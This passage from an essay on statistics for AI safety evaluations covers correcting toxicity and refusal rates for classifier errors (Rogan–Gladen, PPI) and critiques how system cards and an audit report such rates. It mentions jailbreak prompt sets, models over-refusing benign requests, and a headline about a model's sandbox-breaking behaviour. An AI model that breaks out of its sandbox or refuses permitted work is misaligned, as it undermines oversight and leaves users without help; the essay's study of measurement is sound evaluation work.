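| Toxic outputs flagged, of 10,000 outputs | 160 of 200 | 150 of 300 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 294 of 9,800 | 97 of 9,700 |
| Reported toxicity rate | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Model B's true toxicity rate is 1.5 times model A's, but its reported rate is only slightly more than half of model A's. Collecting more outputs would only make this incorrect ranking look more certain.

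Apart from chance, classifier errors can reverse the order of two models only if the error rates differ between them. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models and $J$ is positive, the reported rate always rises with the true rate. Error rates differ when two laboratories use different classifiers, but they can also differ with a single classifier. For example, it may wrongly flag harmless swearing by model A and miss politely worded prejudice from model B.

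### Repeated samples and zero flags

False positives accumulate in the toxicity probability, which counts a prompt as toxic if the classifier flags any of its continuations. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of its outputs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 25 continuations is:

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$$

The harmless model would have a reported toxicity probability of 22%, or 53% if the false positive rate were 3%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because continuations of one prompt tend to share a topic. If the classifier flagged every continuation of 1% of the prompts and nothing else, the toxicity probability would be 1%. An evaluator who reports this metric therefore needs the classifier's error rate for whole sets of 25 continuations, which can't be calculated from the rate for single texts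 alone.

A reported rate of zero can also mislead. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 independent outputs, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is about 0.3%, by the "rule of three" (3 divided by the sample size). Dividing that limit by the classifier's sensitivity gives a limit on the rate of toxic outputs. This is about 0.4% if the sensitivity is 0.80, and 1.2% if it is about 0.25, as Perspective's is on ToxiGen. If the classifier can't detect the kind of abuse the model writes, zero flags set no limit on the toxicity rate.

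A reported rate of zero can come from faulty software. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's own chatbot for taking food and drink orders. The automatic quality check marked none of 100 test conversations as failures, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a collection of 220 conversations, the model acting as judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check's result did not depend on its notes or scores, only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. This was not a safety test, but a safety pipeline could have the same fault. Running some known toxic texts through the whole pipeline would reveal it.

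### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. It comes from solving the formula for $\pi$. Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives:

$$r = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\pi + (1 - Sp)$$

Subtracting $1 - Sp$ and dividing by $J$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the reported rate of 4.5% (4.54% before rounding):

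$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.0454 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.0154}{0.77} = 0.02$$

The numerator removes the flags that the classifier would produce on harmless text, and the denominator corrects for the toxic outputs it misses. The same calculation with model B's error rates changes 2.5% back to 3%, which restores the correct ranking of the models.

The correction can produce a negative estimate. If this classifier reported a rate of 2.5% for some model, the corrected rate would be −0.6%, because a specificity of 0.97 implies a reported rate of at least 3%. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but they should first check whether chance produced unusually few flags or the specificity is wrong for this model. When the classifier flags nothing, the estimate is always zero or negative, so the correction could not have recovered the defects that Zhang and colleagues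 found by reading the conversations.

### How precise the error rates need to be

Evaluators can only estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity. They do this with a calibration sample, a set of responses labeled by both people and the scorer.

A specificity of 0.97 from 200 harmless responses means that the classifier wrongly flagged six of them. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.03 / 200}$, or 1.2 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points. That is more than the 2% toxicity rate the evaluator wants to measure. A few false positives more or less in the calibration sample completely change the corrected rate:

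| False positives among 200 harmless responses | Estimated specificity | Corrected toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.95 | Below zero |

The corrected rate depends far less on the sensitivity than on the false positive rate. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the corrected rate only to 2.3%, and raising it to 0.90 lowers the corrected rate only to 1.8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a related method. When failures are rare, an error in the false positive rate biases the estimate $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity, where $\pi$ is the true failure rate. At a true rate of 2%, that factor is 49.

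Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one variance formula. With $n$ scored outputs, and with $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ toxic responses in the calibration sample:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

The 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The published version of the interval adds a few artificial observations to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. With 1,000 scored outputs and a calibration sample of 200 harmless and 50 toxic responses, the corrected rate is 2.0% with a margin of 3.5 points, so the interval runs from zero to 5.5%. Scoring an unlimited number of outputs would reduce the margin only to 3.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless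 responses.

A calibration sample for a rare event should therefore contain mostly harmless responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then using a simple rule to choose the split. Here the rule gives about eight harmless responses for each toxic one. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both near 1, and minimising the variance formula directly gives about 21 to one. With 200 labels and unlimited scored outputs, the margin is about 3.2 points under either split, compared with 4.3 points for an equal split.

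They also tested the intervals in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 scored items and 200 calibration items. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

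The intervals also worked on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model responses. They contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but it would be useless for a toxicity rate of 2%.

Labelling a random sample of outputs by hand and ignoring the classifier can give a more precise estimate than correcting the classifier's results. For our classifier and a true rate of 2%, a margin of error of half a percentage point would take about 3,000 human labels without the classifier and over 7,000 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a classifier must be for the correction to give the more precise estimate. At a true rate of 2%, a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity would need more than 98% on both. None of the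 seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator scores all the outputs, has people label a random sample of them, and measures how much the scorer overstates the rate in that sample. Subtracting this excess from the reported rate gives the estimate:

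$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{PPI}} = r - (\text{scorer's rate in the sample} - \text{human rate in the sample})$$

Suppose the classifier flags 4.5% of all outputs as toxic. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, it flags 45, but people judge only 20 of the 1,000 to be toxic. The classifier overestimates the rate in the sample by 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected overall estimate is 2.0%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate in the sample and makes a smaller adjustment:

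$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(r - \text{scorer's rate in the sample})$$

If the scorer flags a larger share of the sample than of the full collection, the sample probably contains a larger share of toxic outputs too, so the method slightly lowers the rate estimated from human labels. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the scorer is. At a weight of 0 the scorer has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. For our classifier at a true rate of 2%, the best weight is about 0.35.

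Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does better still. The lowest true rate in their simulations was 10%, but their formulas also apply at 2%. These are the 95% margins for our classifier with 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited scored outputs:

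| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.4 points |
| PPI | 1.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0.7 points |

PPI++ is the only method that improves on using the human labels alone, and the improvement is small. The margins are approximate because 1,000 outputs would contain only about 20 toxic ones.

Chen and colleagues estimated from real Chatbot Arena votes how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the human votes for calibration. PPI++ gave the narrowest 90% intervals, averaging 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But a standard interval from the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. They agreed poorly with people on this task, and a judge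 of obvious abuse should do better.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. PPI requires the labelled sample to contain the same share of toxic text as the outputs under test, and calibration samples often don't. Suppose an evaluator reuses a set with 500 toxic and 500 harmless responses. The classifier flags 400 of the toxic ones and 15 of the harmless ones, a rate of 41.5%, while human labels put it at 50%. PPI would add the missing 8.5 points to the reported 4.5%, giving 13%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 2%, because the set yields the right sensitivity and specificity.

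The two papers therefore recommend different methods mainly because they assume different samples. PPI++ is better for a fresh random sample of the model's own outputs. Rogan–Gladen suits an older or deliberately balanced set, but only if the classifier's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on that set.

Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Of the 10,000 outputs in the first example, the classifier flagged 454. If people labelled all of those, they would find 160 toxic. If they also labelled 500 of the 9,546 unflagged outputs, they would find about two more. Scaling those two up to all the unflagged outputs gives about 38 missed toxic outputs, for a total of 198, or 2.0%. The margin of error is roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the same number of labels on randomly chosen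 outputs. The estimate has to weight each group by its share of all outputs, because pooling the 954 labelled outputs without weights would give a toxicity rate of 17%.

Shen and colleagues use similar groups, based on the judge's confidence. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a plausible range based on the human labels. In a test on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, it cut the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, and by over 30% with the confidence groups when labels were scarce. A 30% cut in squared error makes a typical error about 16% smaller. The method still needs human labels, and it introduces a small bias.

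### When one model's error rates are wrong for another

Estimating a scorer's error rates on one model and reusing them for others saves money on human labels, but it can make the reported rates less accurate. Suppose an evaluator corrects model B's reported 2.5% with the error rates measured on model A. The result is −0.7%, which the evaluator would round up to zero. Model B's true rate is 3%, so the correction would increase the error from 0.5 to 3 percentage points. Model B would also still appear to have a lower rate than model A, whose correct rate is 2%.

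Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. He compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, so he could check the judges against known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

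| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate sets | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, and its interval was far from the true difference. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's ($J$ of 0.38 and 0.09), and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch. Using a separate set for each model removed the false certainty but made the Rogan–Gladen interval too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model but misestimated the size of the difference.

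Fiedler suggests comparing $J$ across models before sharing a calibration set. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, sharing isn't defensible, but an interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 6 to 9 points, depending on the judge. The check also needs human labels for each model, so sharing saves less labeling than intended.

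These were right-or-wrong answers to exam questions, but there is good reason to expect similar problems with toxicity. In HateBench, Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had written only non-hateful text, Perspective would still have flagged about 54% of it. Correcting that rate with the specificity measured on GPT-3.5's texts would give at least 43%, even though the true rate would be zero.

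A classifier's specificity can differ between two models even if its error rate on each type of text is the same for both. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of refusals and 5% of other harmless answers. Its false positive rate is then 2.75% for a model whose harmless responses are half refusals, and 0.95% for a more cautious model whose harmless responses are 90% refusals. Correcting the cautious model's toxicity rate with the other model's specificity would make it look safer than it is.

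Each model needs its own human labels when the models being compared have similar rates or differ noticeably in style, language or refusal rate. So does any model whose developers trained it against the scorer. Sharing labels is easier to justify between versions of one model that write similarly, if a small labelled sample from each shows similar error rates. An impossible corrected rate is a useful warning. For example, with the error rates that Quan and colleagues' judge had in their labelled sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction would turn the 0% rejection rate of ten of their models into −15%.

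### Requiring agreement between two scorers

An evaluator with two scorers can count an output as toxic only if both flag it, or if either one does. Requiring agreement reduces false positives but misses more toxic text, and accepting either flag does the opposite. The table uses a true toxicity rate of 2% and two scorers, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. In the rows with shared errors, both scorers miss the same 12% of toxic outputs and wrongly flag the same 2% of harmless ones.

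| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 80% | 97.0% | 4.5% | 35% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 94% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 96% | 94.1% | 7.7% | 25% |
| Both must flag, shared errors | 72% | 98.0% | 3.4% | 42% |
| Either may flag, shared errors | 88% | 96.0% | 5.7% | 31% |

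If the errors are independent, requiring agreement works very well for a rare event because it nearly eliminates false positives, and the 64% sensitivity is easy to correct for. With 1,000 random human labels, the margin of error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.7.

Shared errors remove most of this benefit. If both scorers flag the same harmless output, it still counts as toxic when both flags are required, and a toxic output that both miss is missed under either rule. In the shared-error example, the margin is still 1.35 points with both flags required. If the two scorers made exactly the same mistakes, either rule would give the same result as one scorer alone.

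The overlap between Jev's and Llama Guard 3's misses suggests that shared errors are likely, so evaluators should not multiply two published error rates to get a combined one. They can instead treat the pair as a single scorer and measure its sensitivity and specificity on the calibration sample.

Counting a response as refused if either of two classifiers flags it, rather than only if both do, makes a model look safer on harmful prompts and more overcautious on benign ones. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used this rule with a small refusal classifier and a Llama judge. It edited models' weights to make them refuse particular kinds of harmful request. On crime-related prompts, the edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful rejection rate from 42.2% to 83.6% and its benign rate from 1.2% to 2.6%. False positives are unlikely to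 explain the 41-point rise, but they could easily account for much of either benign rate. Having people read the flagged benign responses would settle this quickly, because 2.6% of 500 benign prompts is only 13 responses.

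## What published safety reports disclose about these rates

Developers usually release a model with a document, called a system card or model card, that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The main safety figure in recent cards is normally the share of harmful prompts that get a harmless response, counting both refusals and harmless answers. Most cards also report some measure of over-refusal.

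### What the cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers harmless responses to harmful requests and over-refusal of benign ones. Its executive summary describes the results in words. Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused, and its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than that of its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so either result alone would have been misleading.

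OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break OpenAI's policies. The prompts are conversations based on examples from real use. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become too easy. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A chart shows that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones.

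The Astra card also reports refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, each with a 95% confidence interval. The sections on these tests don't identify the grader or report how often it agreed with people. An OpenAI page on its standard evaluations describes an automatic grader that checks whether an output is unsafe.

Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gave changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of rates. A fall of one percentage point could then mean a drop from 20% to 19% or from 2% to 1%. Google also said that its staff had reviewed flagged responses and found that the apparent regressions were overwhelmingly false positives or not serious. That is useful evidence about the scorer, but reading only flagged responses can't reveal the harmful ones it missed. (Google has released newer models since, including one that Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon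 is now available*.)

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a shared benchmark, AILuminate. In version 1.0, from December 2024, a group of safety models labels each response as violating or not, and the tested system gets one of five grades. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A system that never gave a harmful response would still miss that grade if the safety models wrongly flagged one response in 500 (0.2%).

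In this table, "not stated" refers only to the part of the report named in the first column.

| Report | Result | Prompts | Scorer and human validation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5, executive summary | Harmless responses and over-refusal, in words | Harmful and benign requests | Not stated | Margin of error mentioned for election integrity |
| OpenAI, Astra, production benchmarks | Safe completion rate | Difficult cases from real use | Not stated | Warning that scores vary somewhat |
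| OpenAI, Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Share of attacks refused | Attacks written by other models | Not stated | 95% intervals |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's own | Automatic, with human review of flagged responses | Warning that scores vary |
| MLCommons, AILuminate 1.0 | One of five grades | Public practice set, hidden test set | Group of safety models | Broad grades instead of exact rates |

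### Why similar names don't make figures comparable

If Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 99% and OpenAI reported a safe completion rate of 90%, the difference would not show that Anthropic's model is safer, because OpenAI deliberately collected conversations that its models had trouble with, and each company judges responses against its own policies. OpenAI advises against comparing most scores even between its own system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

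Anthropic's categories change too. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic added a category for illegal substances in April 2026, split one category and merged two others. A new category can noticeably lower the overall rate even if the model hasn't changed. If 14 equally weighted categories each score 99.2% and a new one scores 80%, the rate falls to 97.9%. Opus 5.5's small decline came mainly from requests about illegal substances, so it might have been barely visible under the older categories.

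The choice of prompts can also favour a new model over an old one. Other models wrote OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak but have different weaknesses, a test made of attacks that worked on the older one will make the newer one look more robust. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which tests whether Astra's robustness generalises but doesn't remove this advantage. OpenAI's multi-turn test is fairer in this respect because the attackers adapt to each model's answers.

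That test counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, so its results also depend on the number of attempts.

A rate for the bare model also can't be compared with one for a finished product, which may add filters and a system prompt. OpenAI ran its production benchmarks without its system-level safeguards. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

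An over-refusal rate measured on the model alone can be especially far from what users experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Most people can use only Fable, and Anthropic says Fable's classifiers block some benign requests about biology and cybersecurity.

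For the next version, Anthropic published a relative change in the number of blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, which could mean a fall from 10% of requests to 4.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.045%. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, most of the eliminated blocks would have been false positives. A block here may also not count as a rejection, because an older Claude model answers the request instead.

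Developers can also change a rejection rate deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, in its November card, that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. If a model refuses more jailbreak prompts after such an adjustment, it may have become more cautious about the whole subject rather than better at recognizing attacks. Testing it on benign questions about the same subject would help to distinguish the two.

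### An audit with public prompts and judges

The most detailed public alternative to the developers' own figures is *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas that used downloadable models, published prompts and open-weight judges. They ran four datasets (OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD) through each model with random sampling switched off, and collected over 7.1 million responses. They report testing 21 models, but their results list 22.

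Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The researchers used these labels to calculate an over-refusal rate on the benign prompts and a harmful compliance rate on the toxic ones. OR-Bench has 80,359 benign prompts but only 655 toxic ones, so its harmful compliance rates are much less precise than its over-refusal rates. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the highest harmful compliance rate, 29.71%, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

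A second judge, Qwen2.5-32B, also labelled the responses. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly (0.990), but their harmful compliance rates correlated much less (0.356). For the same Llama-3.1-8B responses on ToxiGen, the over-refusal rate was 8.61% with one judge and 8.71% with the other, but harmful compliance was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge, about a tenfold difference. The judges' labels differed mainly on indirect help and on answers with disclaimers or safety warnings.

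The human check doesn't show which judge is better. One of the researchers reportedly reviewed 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges had disagreed on all 50, those two numbers couldn't add up to more than 50. The paper's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to review.

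The published XSTest rates also appear to use the wrong denominator. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so an over-refusal rate should be a multiple of 1/250, or 0.4%. The published rates are instead multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided by all 450 prompts. Llama-3-8B's 4.22%, for example, is 19 of 450. If all 19 were refusals of safe prompts, the correct rate is 19 of 250, or 7.6%. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate would rise from 12.44% to 28% when divided by the 200 unsafe prompts.

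Al Hasan and Biswas also compared how models treat prompts about different groups. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than benign ones, so a group with more toxic prompts in the dataset will have a higher refusal rate even if the model treats every group alike. To correct for this, they reweighted each group's refusal rates to the mix of toxic and benign prompts in the whole dataset:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{group, adjusted}) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{group}, t)\,P(t)$$

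Here $t$ is either toxic or benign. Suppose a model refuses 60% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 40% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 60% of those about another, the raw refusal rates are 27% and 38%. Weighting toxic and benign prompts equally gives both groups an adjusted rate of 32.5%.

The gap between the raw and adjusted rates is −5.5 points for one group and +5.5 for the other. It reflects only the mix of prompts, because the model treats the groups identically. The paper explains this in its method but mislabels positive gaps as "over-protection" in its results. ToxiGen has a nearly even balance of toxic and benign prompts, so the adjustment is small. For Llama-3-8B, the largest gap is 1.16 points.

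The audit's conclusion that models protect disabled people less well also needs caution. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate of 4.22%. But no other model had a clearly higher rate for either mental or physical disability than for every other group, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate for mental disability (0.05%) was its lowest for any group. The evidence that over-refusal varies between groups is better. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts about Jewish people, nearly double its overall rate.

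### Is 98.76% better than 97.27%?

In an older card, Anthropic reported harmless response rates of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the newer model refuses harmful requests more reliably. The corresponding harm rates are 1.24% and 2.73%, so the newer model's rate is less than half the older one's.

With about 670 independent responses per model, a gap of 1.49 percentage points would just exceed its 95% margin of error. A larger test would make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it would not reduce the grader's errors.

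If the grader has the same error rates for both models, the models are ranked correctly and the true gap is probably larger than the reported one. But a small difference in false positive rates could produce the whole gap. Suppose both models give harmful responses to 1% of requests and the grader flags 90% of those. The published figures would result if it also wrongly flagged 1.8% of Opus 4's harmless responses and 0.3% of Opus 4.1's.

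The difference is less likely to come from the grader missing more of Opus 4.1's harmful responses. Suppose the two models were equally harmful and the grader had no false positives. If it caught 90% of Opus 4's harmful responses, it would have to catch only 41% of Opus 4.1's. Two versions of one model probably write too similarly for the grader's catch rates to differ that much.

The published percentages don't rule out a 1.5-point difference in false positives. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, changing the judge moved one model's harm rate by one point, and the low correlation between judges means the changes weren't the same for every model. Opus 4.1 may well be the safer of the two, but grader error could plausibly account for the whole gap.

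Human labels could settle the question. If each model had given 10,000 responses, the grader would have flagged 273 from Opus 4 and 124 from Opus 4.1. People could label all 397, plus 1,000 random unflagged responses from each model, without knowing which model wrote each one. If they found no harm in the unflagged samples, the rule of three would put the rate of missed harm below about 0.3% for each model, at 95% confidence. The labels on the flagged responses would then show how much of the gap is real. This would take about 2,400 labels, which a large developer could easily afford.

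A more recent pair of models has a similar gap in the other direction. *Section 8* gives Mythos Preview's harmless response rate as 97.84%, about 1.4 points below that of Opus 4.6. The same uncertainty about false positives applies to this gap.

### Whether to withhold prompts and graders

The usual reasons for keeping safety prompts private are contamination and misuse. Public prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then learn to handle those prompts without becoming safer in general. This weakens Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, because developers could have trained on any of its four datasets. Publishing jailbreak prompts that still work would help attackers. Tests based on real conversations, such as OpenAI's, also raise privacy concerns.

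These reasons justify withholding some things more than others. Benign prompts for measuring over-refusal give attackers very little, so contamination is the only good reason to hide them. A developer could publish the old prompts whenever it replaces the set. Publishing a grader could let developers train models to satisfy it and let attackers practise against it. Neither risk applies to publishing the number of prompts, the labelling rule, the grader's version or a table of the grader's errors for each model.

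Anyone can spot the impossible XSTest percentages in Al Hasan and Biswas's paper because the prompt counts are public. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health results 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the evaluations. If a private test contains a similar mistake, readers depend on the developer to find it.

Outsiders can check a test even if its prompts stay private. AILuminate hides its official test prompts from developers but releases practice prompts that show what the test is like. Developers already give some outsiders early access to their models. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were among those that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Under a similar arrangement, outside reviewers could confidentially relabel a random sample of graded responses and publish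 only the grader's error rates.
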